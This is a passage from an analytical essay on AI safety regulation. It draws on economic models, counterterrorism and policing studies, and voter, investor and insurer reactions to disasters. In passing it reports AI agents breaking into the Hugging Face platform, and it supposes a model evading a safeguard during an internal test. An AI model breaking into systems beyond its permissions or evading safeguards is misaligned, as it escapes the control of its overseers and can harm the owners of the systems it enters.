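Without a rule, each company adds 0.25. When the specialist has to reach 0.40, the developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the specialist will make up the difference. The final product is then less safe than it would be without the rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with almost nothing.

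Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue and their costs have this form. They also prove that suitable minimums for both companies can leave both better off and make the product safer, as in the last row. The companies could not reach that outcome by agreement, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the developer had done its part. The rule solves this commitment problem, as a legal cap on repression does.

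*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that minimum standards do not backfire in a similar market. In its model, several competing specialists negotiate fees with one developer, and the benefit of safety spending follows patterns from machine-learning research. A minimum standard for either the developer or the specialists increases safety spending. But a strict standard reduces profits, which may slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes Laufer and colleagues' different result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

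The risk that a rule backfires is therefore something to check for in each market, not a general objection to regulation. Neither model is much help with catastrophes, because Tsoy explicitly excludes them and Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a quality that customers pay for. Both models suggest that it matters which companies a rule covers. Tsoy finds that the developer may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit, so a rule that applies only to specialists may miss the company that most needs one.

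An older model shows how a rule can be too broad. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies teams that can follow safety precautions or ignore them to go faster. When ignoring precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the teams are collectively better off taking the risk if the chance of disaster is below about 33%. If the chance is above about 78%, they follow precautions without any rule. Punishing risky behavior is useful between those two levels but harmful below the lower one.

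Han and colleagues suggest letting teams choose whether to promise to be safe, and punishing only those who break the promise. This way, nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. Unlike AI companies' voluntary commitments, these promises are binding once a team makes them. The thresholds would be far lower for a technology that endangered the public, because the model assumes that a disaster destroys only the gains of the team that took the risk. An outsider would hardly accept a 33% chance of catastrophe for faster progress.

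### Rivals outside the law

A national law doesn't bind foreign developers. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, people who ask why companies don't stop building dangerous AI are usually told that if one side doesn't build it, the other will.

In the two-firm example, a cap on one firm lowers the probability of disaster from 0.4 to 0.3, so the objection is wrong if the race itself is the only danger. But the cap also raises the uncapped firm's expected share of the prize from one half to three quarters. Suppose that this share is its chance of winning, and that only a win by the uncapped firm could lead to a later disaster. The cap then raises the total risk only if the chance of disaster after such a win is above about 44%, so the case against a one-sided cap depends heavily on how much more dangerous the uncapped firm would be as the winner.

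The result also depends on how the rival reacts. The calculation assumes that the rival is already racing at full speed and will continue. If it could go faster, for instance by hiring the capped firm's researchers, the cap would look worse. If it slowed down because it no longer had to keep up, as the other labs do in Gan's scenario, the cap would look better. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that the rival's own view of the danger matters too, because a rival that thinks the hazard is high enough will slow down to protect itself, with or without a treaty. They think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

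Gan's common rules reduce risk much less when the labs have limited time. With no rival outside the rule, three labs could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If they can delay by only 12 months, the best common speed limit reduces it to 47%. The longer learning policy in his other paper does much better within the same 12 months, because it changes how the labs use their computing power as well as how fast they go. A country with a limited lead may therefore gain more from rules about how to use the time than from a simple speed limit.

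### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Instead of setting limits in advance, a government could make developers pay for the harm they cause. In the 1980s, the legal economist Steven Shavell explained why this can fail. Liability leads a firm to take proper care only if it expects to pay for all the harm. A firm with too few assets can't pay in full, and even a rich firm may avoid paying if victims can't identify the cause or prove it in court. A regulator can require precautions before anyone is harmed. But Shavell also saw an advantage in liability, because firms often know more than regulators about their risks and how to reduce them.

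Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $0.5 billion would remove the risk, and it is worth taking because the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its expected liability is $0.1 billion, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes, and this is true of every company if the catastrophe is large enough.

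Insurance may solve part of this problem. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that insurers can act as private regulators. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for riskier conduct and refuse to cover the worst risks. If the developer in the example needed $100 billion of coverage, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and nothing with it, so the developer would take the precaution.

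This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. The coverage must also be large enough. If insurers offered only $30 billion, the developer and its insurer together would have $40 billion at stake. The precaution would reduce their expected losses by $0.4 billion, which is less than it costs.

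Trout sees considerable potential for insurance to make frontier AI safer, but doesn't expect the market to achieve this by itself. He proposes a narrow legal mandate that would require developers to insure against catastrophes rather than routine losses, preferably with one specialized insurer that they own jointly. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, since it would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the article.

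An insurance mandate is a binding limit, because a developer that can't get coverage is not allowed to operate. It moves the judgment about each risk from the developer to an insurer with its own money at stake, rather than to a government agency. That may be an advantage where the insurer knows more than the agency would. But an insurer can go bankrupt, so it has no reason to worry about losses beyond what it can pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. This requires the developer to face a large enough cost before the disaster, since no court or insurer could make it pay afterwards.

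## Field data: limits on state force in counterterrorism, emergencies and policing

In practice, a legal limit can reduce attacks in the way Dragu and Polborn describe only if repression makes communities less willing to help, and if the help regained through the limit prevents more attacks than the forbidden force would have. Researchers have tested the first condition mainly with surveys, and the second mainly by counting attacks after governments used more or less force.

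Most of this work is about government restraint, which means using less force for any reason. Binding limits are one possible reason, but only a few studies look at them directly.

### Whether repression costs the police help

For *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing* (2010), Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq surveyed 300 Muslims in New York City by telephone in 2009, with a response rate of 47%. They asked respondents how often they thought the police used various tactics and how fairly they thought the police behaved. They also asked how willing respondents would be to work with the police and to report possible threats, such as someone visiting radical websites.

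The table shows standardized coefficients. A coefficient of 0.27 means that willingness is 0.27 standard deviations higher when a belief is one standard deviation stronger, holding the other answers constant. Asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Belief | Willingness to work with police | Willingness to report threats |
|---|---|---|
| The police carry out policy fairly | 0.27* | 0.07 |
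| The authorities consult the community when making policy | 0.11 | 0.19* |
| Society discriminates against Muslims | −0.22* | −0.18* |
| The police often single out Muslims for searches and arrests | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| The police often use informants and surveillance | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| The police often harass Muslims | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The tactics seem to matter little, but this is partly because the calculation holds perceived fairness constant. People who thought the police often harassed or searched Muslims also thought the police were less fair, so any harm that harsh tactics did by seeming unfair appears in the table under fairness. Without these adjustments, the correlation between perceived police intrusion and a combined measure of legitimacy and cooperation was −0.19. The direction is consistent with the model, but the correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation between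 people.

The correlation also varied with opinions about the threat. It was −0.26 among people who didn't consider terrorism a serious problem and −0.08, which was not statistically significant, among those who did. So a community that shares the public's alarm may tolerate more intrusion when the government is most tempted to intrude. But it may not tolerate harassment, for which the correlation was about the same in both groups.

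Tyler and colleagues found no strong connection between perceived covert intrusion and judgments of police fairness. This fits poorly with the model, in which law matters most where the community can't see what officials are doing. But the survey took place two years before the Associated Press exposed the New York Police Department's large program of spying on Muslim neighborhoods, so many respondents may not have known about the spying.

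A London survey had similar results on fairness. For *Mechanisms for Eliciting Cooperation in Counterterrorism Policing*, Huq, Tyler and Schulhofer (2011) interviewed 300 Muslims in London in early 2010. Perceived fairness predicted both kinds of cooperation better than the perceived effectiveness of the police or severity of the threat. People who saw the police as legitimate were also more willing to cooperate in New York, but not in London. Murphy, Madon and Cherney (2017) also found a link between perceived fairness and willingness to cooperate among 800 Australian Muslims.

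All these surveys measure what people say they would do. They also can't establish the direction of causation, because someone who already trusts the police may judge them fair and offer to help for the same reason. Tyler and colleagues point out that they did not measure how valuable the public's help is, so the surveys can't show whether losing it outweighs the direct effect of repression.

These findings suggest that a rule about how officers treat people and reach decisions, like the second-order rules Holmes favors, might win more cooperation than a cap on the number of searches. How the rule is made may also matter, since people who thought the authorities had consulted their community were more willing to report threats.

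### Northern Ireland

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examines six British measures against republican violence between 1969 and 1992 and estimates how each changed the hazard rate of new attacks. Three measures preceded an increase in risk: internment without trial, the policy of treating paramilitary prisoners as ordinary criminals while local forces took over more security work, and the killing of three Irish Republican Army (IRA) members in Gibraltar. Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops in 1972, preceded a significant fall. The other two seem to have had no effect, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance.

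Attacks became more likely both after internment, which set the ordinary courts aside, and after the policy that put prisoners back under ordinary criminal law, so the pattern doesn't fit a simple contrast between lawful and lawless methods. The effects are also hard to isolate because governments introduce such measures during crises, when violence may be about to rise or fall for other reasons. Motorman came in the deadliest year of the conflict, so some decline might have followed anyway.

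A later paper, *Counterterrorism Killings and Provisional IRA Bombings, 1970-1998* (Gill, Piazza and Horgan, 2016), found that bombings increased after security forces killed civilians along with IRA members. Killing only IRA members had little or no effect on the number of bombings.

*Killing Range* (Gill, Horgan and colleagues, 2013) examined deaths from bombs instead, and its results are more favorable to force. When security forces killed members of the IRA, bombs killed fewer people overall, although a year with no civilian bomb deaths also became less likely. When security forces killed innocent Catholics in the county where an IRA brigade operated, the brigade's bombs killed more people.

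### House demolitions and other measures in Israel

During the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000 to 2005, the Israeli army demolished 628 houses as punishment because suicide attackers or people it linked to attacks had lived there. In 2004 and 2005, it also demolished 1,172 houses because of their location, for example near the Egyptian border or beside a road that settlers used, without accusing the residents of anything.

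Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, used this difference to compare targeted and untargeted force. They measured the change in the number of suicide attackers from each district in the month after demolitions, allowing for lasting differences between districts and for changes from year to year. Two additional punitive demolitions, roughly one standard deviation, reduced the number of attackers by 11.7%, an effect that faded over the following months. Eight additional precautionary demolitions, also about one standard deviation, increased the number by 48.7%. Each additional day of curfew was associated with about 6% more attackers.

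The result for precautionary demolitions is less robust than the one for punitive demolitions. It is statistically significant only if the comparison leaves out Rafah, where the army destroyed 619 houses in 2004, and only for districts, not for individual towns and villages.

The main threat to the result for punitive demolitions is that the army may have made arrests in the same places at the same time. Benmelech and colleagues had no arrest figures by district, but their estimate barely changed when they excluded demolitions carried out soon after an attack, the period when other measures were most likely. They also argue that the timing of most demolitions was partly accidental, because it depended on how long the army took to confirm a suspect's role and get the Supreme Court's authorization.

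If these findings are right, a law against punitive demolitions would have made suicide attacks somewhat more likely for a month or so, while a law against precautionary demolitions would have made them less likely. Many people would accept the added risk from the first law. About 4,000 people lived in the houses the army demolished as punishment, and human rights groups told the Supreme Court that the policy punished the innocent. The estimate covers only suicide attacks, so it doesn't show whether the demolitions provoked other kinds.

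Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, studied a much wider range of measures. They used news reports to classify Israeli actions toward Palestinians from 1987 to 2004 on a scale from full concessions to deadly force. They then tested whether the numbers of conciliatory and repressive actions in one month predicted the number of Palestinian attacks in the next, controlling for attacks in the previous four months. The percentages and turning points below follow from their coefficients.

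| Period | Average conciliatory actions a month | More conciliatory actions | One more repressive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First uprising, 1987–1993 | 4 | Attacks rise until about 7 actions, then fall | No clear effect |
| Oslo peace process, 1993–2000 | 10 | Attacks rise until about 12 actions, then fall | No clear effect |
| Second uprising, 2000–2004 | 8 | About 5% fewer attacks for each action | About 2% more attacks |

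Repression did not predict fewer attacks in any of these periods. But the results for conciliation are less encouraging than the article's title implies. In the first two periods, the average month had too few conciliatory actions to reach the turning point, so one more usually went with more attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that making only a few gestures may have looked insincere.

Their design is open to reverse causation. A government that expects a quiet month may make concessions more easily, and one that has intelligence about coming attacks will make more raids. They also could not study pure conciliation, because Israel took at least one repressive action every month.

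The two Israeli studies are compatible because Dugan and Chenoweth count arrests, curfews, missile strikes and demolitions together. That total can show no deterrent effect even if one of the tactics does deter attacks.

Targeting doesn't explain every result. Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya compared villages that Russian forces had shelled indiscriminately with similar villages they hadn't shelled. Dugan and Chenoweth report that the shelling reduced insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months. Benmelech and colleagues cite one study that found violence in Iraq rose after coalition forces killed civilians, and another that found terrorism in Pakistan declined after American drone strikes on senior al Qaeda leaders. So repression doesn't always backfire, and even indiscriminate repression probably doesn't always do so. Most of these studies measure effects over weeks or months,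 which is too short to detect a slow loss of trust.

### Comparing countries

In 2010, Walsh and Piazza compared terrorism in about 150 countries. They used a nine-point index of how far governments refrained from torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and extrajudicial killings. A one-point improvement from the worst score was associated with 17% to 40% fewer attacks the following year, depending on how they counted attacks. Further improvements were associated with smaller reductions.

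Terrorism may also cause repression, which would produce the same pattern. *Transnational Terror and Human Rights* (2009), an earlier article by the same two researchers, found that repeated attacks led governments to carry out more killings and disappearances, though not more torture or political imprisonment. They later described these effects as very small. The standard remedy is to find something that changes a government's rights record without otherwise affecting terrorism. They tried dozens of candidates and none worked, so they measured rights a year before the attacks instead. That helps less if a conflict lasts for many years and drives both repression and terrorism.

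Walsh and Piazza also tested the effect of institutional constraints on the executive, such as a strong legislature or independent courts. These constraints are closer to binding limits than what the rights index measures. Quan Li found in 2005 that countries with tighter constraints suffered more international terrorist attacks, but constraints had no significant effect in Walsh and Piazza's main results. They conclude that how governments use their power matters more than how they are structured.

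Walsh and Piazza compare countries with the same rights record, so if constraints work by preventing abuse, the comparison leaves out their main benefit. The results therefore don't show that limits are useless, but they also don't rule out that limits increase attacks. For domestic attacks, the figures are compatible with anything from about 4% fewer to 44% more attacks for each step up a seven-point scale of constraints. In the data for 1998 to 2004, countries that had been democracies for more than 15 years also had about twice as many attacks as otherwise similar countries.

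### When the rule itself is the subject

Israel's history shows why voluntary restraint and a binding limit can have different effects even when the government's conduct is the same. The army carried out few punitive demolitions after 1992 and none between 1998 and the autumn of 2001, when it resumed them. The cabinet formally renewed the policy in July 2002, just after a bombing at the Hebrew University. The government had been free to resume demolitions at any time, so Palestinians had little reason to count on the pause. Testing whether a binding limit would have earned more trust would require comparing places where officials behaved alike but only some were legally bound to, and none of the studies above does that.

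Emergency constitutions come closer, because they fix in advance which powers an executive gains in a crisis. In a 2022 article on the misuse of these powers, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared deaths from natural disasters across countries. For disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. The finding surprised them, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

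Floods are a favorable case for Locke's argument because speed matters and no enemy is studying the rules, so if extra powers save many lives anywhere, they should do so here. But the conditions that shape a country's constitution may also affect how well it handles floods. For example, a state with weak public services and a history of strongmen may give its president sweeping powers and also be bad at evacuating people. Because constitutions rarely change, it is hard to separate their effect from that of other differences between countries.

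In August 1972, the New York police department adopted a shooting rule stricter than state law. It prohibited warning shots, sharply restricted shooting at fleeing suspects and required a review whenever an officer fired. James Fyfe, a New York police officer who became a criminologist, examined every shooting that officers reported from 1971 to 1975 and reported in 1979 that the number of officers who fired their guns in an average week fell by about 30% after the rule. The decline was steepest for shots at fleeing suspects. Fewer officers were injured or killed, although opponents of such rules expect the opposite.

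Fyfe's study compares one city before and after the rule, and the starting point makes the rule look better than it otherwise would. Militants ambushed and killed several New York officers in 1971 and early 1972, so the danger to police might have fallen without any change in policy. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that the earlier freedom to shoot protected officers. Individual officers could not lift the rule, but the department could, so for the community it was a weaker limit than a statute.

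Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer's 2020 study of investigations into police misconduct is the most important evidence on the other side. The US Justice Department can investigate a police force for a pattern of unlawful conduct, and these investigations often end in negotiated reforms that a court enforces. Devi and Fryer compared crime in investigated cities with crime elsewhere. On average, homicide and total crime fell after investigations that did not follow a widely publicized case of deadly force. But they estimate that the five investigations that did follow such cases, in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Riverside and Ferguson, led to almost 900 additional homicides and almost 34,000 additional felonies over two years.

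Devi and Fryer attribute the increase mainly to a sudden withdrawal by the police. In Chicago, contacts between officers and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the announcement. It is hard to separate the effect of the investigation from that of the killing and protests that prompted it. Devi and Fryer note that crime did not rise in the same way in cities that had a notorious case but no investigation, but five cities are a small sample. At about the time of the announcement, Chicago officers also had to start filling in a longer form for every street stop, under an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union.

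The police in Chicago cut back on lawful work as well as abuse, whereas an executive in Dragu and Polborn's model who faces a cap keeps using force up to that cap. Part of the reason may be that an investigation is not a binding limit. It exposes officers to later blame without establishing in advance which actions are safe. New York's rule specified which shots officers could not fire and did not restrict the rest of their work.

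## Field data: what voters and investors notice about risk

Executives who ask for discretion often point out that someone will punish them if they misuse it. A president answers to voters, and the leader of a frontier developer answers to investors and, less directly, to customers and insurers. How much this protects anyone depends on what each group sees, how soon, and how much of the harm it would suffer itself.

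### Voters after an attack

Dragu and Polborn assume that an attack makes an incumbent less likely to stay in office. Gassebner, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2008), in *Terrorism and electoral accountability*, found that governments do tend to lose office after terrorism, and that more severe attacks have a larger effect. According to the University of Groningen's *Terrorist attacks cut short cabinet term of office* (2008), a summary of Jong-A-Pin's doctoral research, terrorism matters more to a government's survival than inflation or economic growth. Large attacks during an election period especially reduce a government's chances of staying in office.

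These are averages, and the causation is uncertain. Terrorists may attack governments that already look weak, and a civil conflict can produce both attacks and changes of government. People other than voters can also end a government. *Terrorism and cabinet duration* (Gassebner, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, 2011) uses a simple model of coalitions to show that an attack may lengthen or shorten a cabinet's life, whichever way it moves public opinion.

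The train bombings in Madrid on March 11, 2004 allow a cleaner comparison. Spain held an election three days later, but many Spaniards living abroad had voted before the attack. The economist José García Montalvo compared how votes cast before and after the attack had changed since earlier elections. He concluded that the governing People's Party, which lost, would have won without the attack. Some of the voters' anger may have been about the government's insistence that Basque separatists were responsible, rather than its failure to prevent the bombings.

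Voters sometimes rally behind a leader instead. George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51% just before September 11 to 90% about two weeks later. In Israel, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found that an attack in a locality within three months of an election raised the right-wing parties' vote share there by 1.35 percentage points. Such a shift would hurt a left-wing government and help a right-wing one, as in Di Lonardo's model. The electoral incentive exists, but depends on when the attack happens and who is in power. An incumbent who expects voters to rally has less to lose from an attack than Dragu and Polborn assume.

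### Credit for prevention

People readily notice an attack but mostly don't see the work that prevents one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Using data from 1988 to 2004, Malhotra (2012), in *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, estimates that doubling relief payments before an election gains the incumbent about half a percentage point of the vote.

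Half a point can decide a close state, but it is a small share of the vote. The larger problem is that preparedness won no votes. A president who moves money from relief to preparedness loses a few votes now, and much of the benefit may come under a successor.

Later evidence on voters is more favorable. In a 2011 study of presidential and gubernatorial elections from 1970 to 2006, John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage, which nobody controls, but reacted much more strongly to how officials responded. When a president refused a governor's request for federal aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. Voters can evidently tell which of two officials to blame when the decision is public and easy to understand.

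Voters may care about prevention even though they don't reward it. They may distrust politicians' motives, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, or not know what their government spends on preparedness. If they don't know, publicizing this spending might improve officials' incentives without limiting their discretion. Publicity would help less in counterterrorism, where the government keeps much of the useful work secret.

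### What Americans want from AI policy

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a February survey reported in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026), 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". The other options were "at about the right pace" and "not sure". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same result from a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the research center AP-NORC, in which 64% thought development was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow.

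OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face between the two polls, yet the main figure hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the incident didn't change opinion, because the polls differ. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) doesn't list that option among the answers to the AP-NORC question.

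Americans also want the government to act. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 65% of 1,330 adult citizens said it had done "too little" to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Questions like these leave out the possible drawbacks of caution. A December 2025 poll of 1,001 voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, offered a choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement.

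Voters agree much less about who should have the discretion. In the same Fox News poll, 28% thought the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Many people are suspicious of the companies' motives. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of respondents thought AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power", although 71% also thought they were doing so to "make scientific and medical advancements".

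Many adults also distrust both political parties on AI. Labow reports that 39% think neither can do a good job, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% trust the Republicans more. This may weaken politicians' electoral incentive to provide protection, even if voters strongly want it, because someone who trusts neither party has little reason to switch after a disaster.

Demand may also be broad but shallow. In a June poll by Echelon Insights (2026), only 4% of voters picked AI as their first or second most important issue, compared with 46% for the cost of living. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters at about the same time, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. The title is a little unfair, since people who care about a danger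 may still leave it off such a list if they think politicians can't do anything about it.

The result also depends on how concrete the danger is. In the October poll in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of many job losses, compared with 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction.

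### Voting on what is visible

AI suddenly seemed much more important to voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

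Part of the jump since June comes from the form of the question. In June, respondents could list only two issues, whereas voters leaving polling stations could call any number of issues major. It is also unclear how much of the 56% in the NBC poll concerned AI itself. Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centers, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% gave that answer about "AI and data centers".

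People oppose data centers for many reasons that have nothing to do with dangerous models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15%, utility bills in 10%, and a broad distrust of AI and its industry in 13%. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers.

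Nazzaro and Frazin point out that data centers are one of the few tangible signs of AI development. Voters can see a building and a power bill, but not a company's decision to shorten its safety tests. Voters in Bueno de Mesquita's model of counterterrorism likewise reward only what they can see. A ban on new data centers is a binding limit on computing power rather than on unsafe deployment. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model of the AI race, fewer resources can even make a race between a few firms more dangerous.

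### Shareholders after an accident

Investors usually react within days. Economists measure the reaction with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price with an estimate of the change expected from the market's movement alone. The difference is roughly what investors expect the event to cost the company.

Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman used this method in a 1988 article on serious accidents at US airlines. Shareholders lost about 1% of their investment on average, far less than an accident cost society as a whole. Passengers hardly reacted to accidents before the government deregulated the airlines in 1978, and there was only weak evidence that they reacted to accidents after that.

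Insurers pay most of the compensation after a crash, so a 1% fall doesn't necessarily mean the incentive is weak. Shareholders lose whatever the policy doesn't cover, plus any increase in premiums. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines' share prices fell when their pilots were at fault but not when the airline was blameless. So investors did distinguish bad management from bad luck, at least after a crash.

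The reaction to chemical disasters was similar on average. In a 2010 article, Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost 1.3% of their market value over the next two days. They lost an additional $164 million for each casualty and $1 billion if the explosion released toxic chemicals. The figure per casualty is more than ten times what US regulators usually count as the value of preventing a death, but it likely includes much more than the casualties, because explosions that hurt more people probably also destroy more equipment and bring more lawsuits.

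In a 2005 study of 478 environmental violations by public companies, Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that shareholders lost about as much as the companies paid in legal penalties, including damages and cleanup costs. There was little further loss to suggest that customers and suppliers had turned away. By contrast, Karpoff and two other colleagues found in a 2008 study that accounting fraud led to reputational losses more than seven times as large as the legal penalties.

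This is probably because fraud hurts the people a company does business with, who can stop trusting it, while pollution mostly hurts strangers. AI can cause both kinds of harm. A model that invents legal cases hurts the lawyer who pays for it, and the developer may lose a customer. A model that helps someone build a weapon hurts people who never bought anything from the developer. When the harm falls on strangers, investors mainly react to the penalties they expect courts and regulators to impose. Investors can strengthen a legal rule because they react long before a court does, but they can't replace the rule.

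The oil company BP lost more than half its market value within about two months of the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010, and the disaster eventually cost it more than $60 billion. BP had enough money to pay, and US law made it liable for much of the damage. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million over the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. The difference between what the two companies paid is a poor measure of which accident did more harm.

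### When profit supports safety

In some industries, precautions that protect the public also protect revenue. After US states restructured their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. In a 2014 article, Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the others before and after the sales, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Contrary to some critics' expectations, safety at the sold reactors did not deteriorate, and some measures improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

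A company that sells power at market prices earns nothing from a reactor that is shut down, so it has a strong reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. Hausman's results are good evidence against the idea that profit always undermines safety. But they show only what the profit motive did under a strict regulator, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at all these plants and could close an unsafe one under either kind of owner. Meltdowns are too rare to appear in the comparison, so Hausman used less serious events, which may or may not predict meltdowns.

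An AI company likewise loses money when its model is unreliable. But a model can work well for millions of paying customers and still be able to help an attacker, or behave badly in situations that rarely arise. Fixing these faults may bring in no revenue.

### How investors and customers have reacted to AI companies

For AI, there are striking individual cases but little systematic evidence. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed Google's chatbot, Bard, making a factual error about a telescope. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Neither event put anyone in danger. Investors worried that Alphabet had fallen behind its rivals and that demand for Nvidia's chips would fall, and reactions like these push a leader to move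 faster.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's value fell by roughly $1 trillion in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal that November. The board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from the White House. Although the scandal concerned governance rather than safety, it shows that a leader whom investors consider hard to replace is difficult to punish, because shareholders may lose more from the dismissal than from the misconduct. Similarly, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, major investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days.

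Customers can be forgiving too. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts praising Hitler. Less than a week later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials had presumably negotiated most of the contract before the posts appeared, but they did not cancel it.

### Insurers

Insurers have more reason than most investors to worry about a disaster, because they share the losses but not the profits. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims linked to AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in one widely used model that caused thousands of losses at once.

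A month earlier, the same newspaper had reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true amount was much lower. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the harm that developers warn about. An insurer with so little at stake has little reason to pay for close inspections.

Some insurers have instead begun to cover AI failures. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools perform worse than they did when Armilla first assessed them. This gives the insurer a reason to test the tool. But the policy covers ordinary failures that happen often enough for insurers to estimate their cost, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe.

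### Near misses

People would do better if they learned from near misses, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In experiments on hurricanes published in 2011, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who had escaped earlier storms by luck treated that luck as evidence of safety and were less willing to protect themselves against the next storm. In later experiments by the same researchers, the effect reversed when the description of a near miss made clear how close it had come to disaster.

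The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the danger clear. It released little radiation, but it ruined a reactor, and television covered the crisis for days. Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis found that electric utilities' shares fell afterwards, and fell more for companies with nuclear plants. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates reactors. An insurer owned jointly by the operators later began using these ratings when setting premiums.

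An AI near miss is harder to see than a damaged reactor. When a model evades a safeguard during an internal test and an employee catches it, there is no physical damage for journalists to film. Voters and investors learn about it only if the company reports it or somebody leaks it.

The table compares the audiences as they would affect decisions about AI. Several entries are judgments from the evidence above rather than measurements.

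| Audience | What it sees | Delay before it can act | Share of the harm it bears | Power to punish | Reaction to near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Disasters, relief and visible projects such as data centers | Up to several years, until the next election | Most of the harm within the country | Can remove officials, but not company leaders | Weak, unless the danger is vivid |
| Public shareholders | Accidents, lawsuits, sales and rivals' products | Hours or days | No more than the value of their shares | Can sell, and can vote if founders lack control | Strong if they expect costly new rules |
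| Private investors | Revenue, and internal reports if they sit on the board | Often months, until the next funding round | No more than they invested | Can refuse more money | Unclear |
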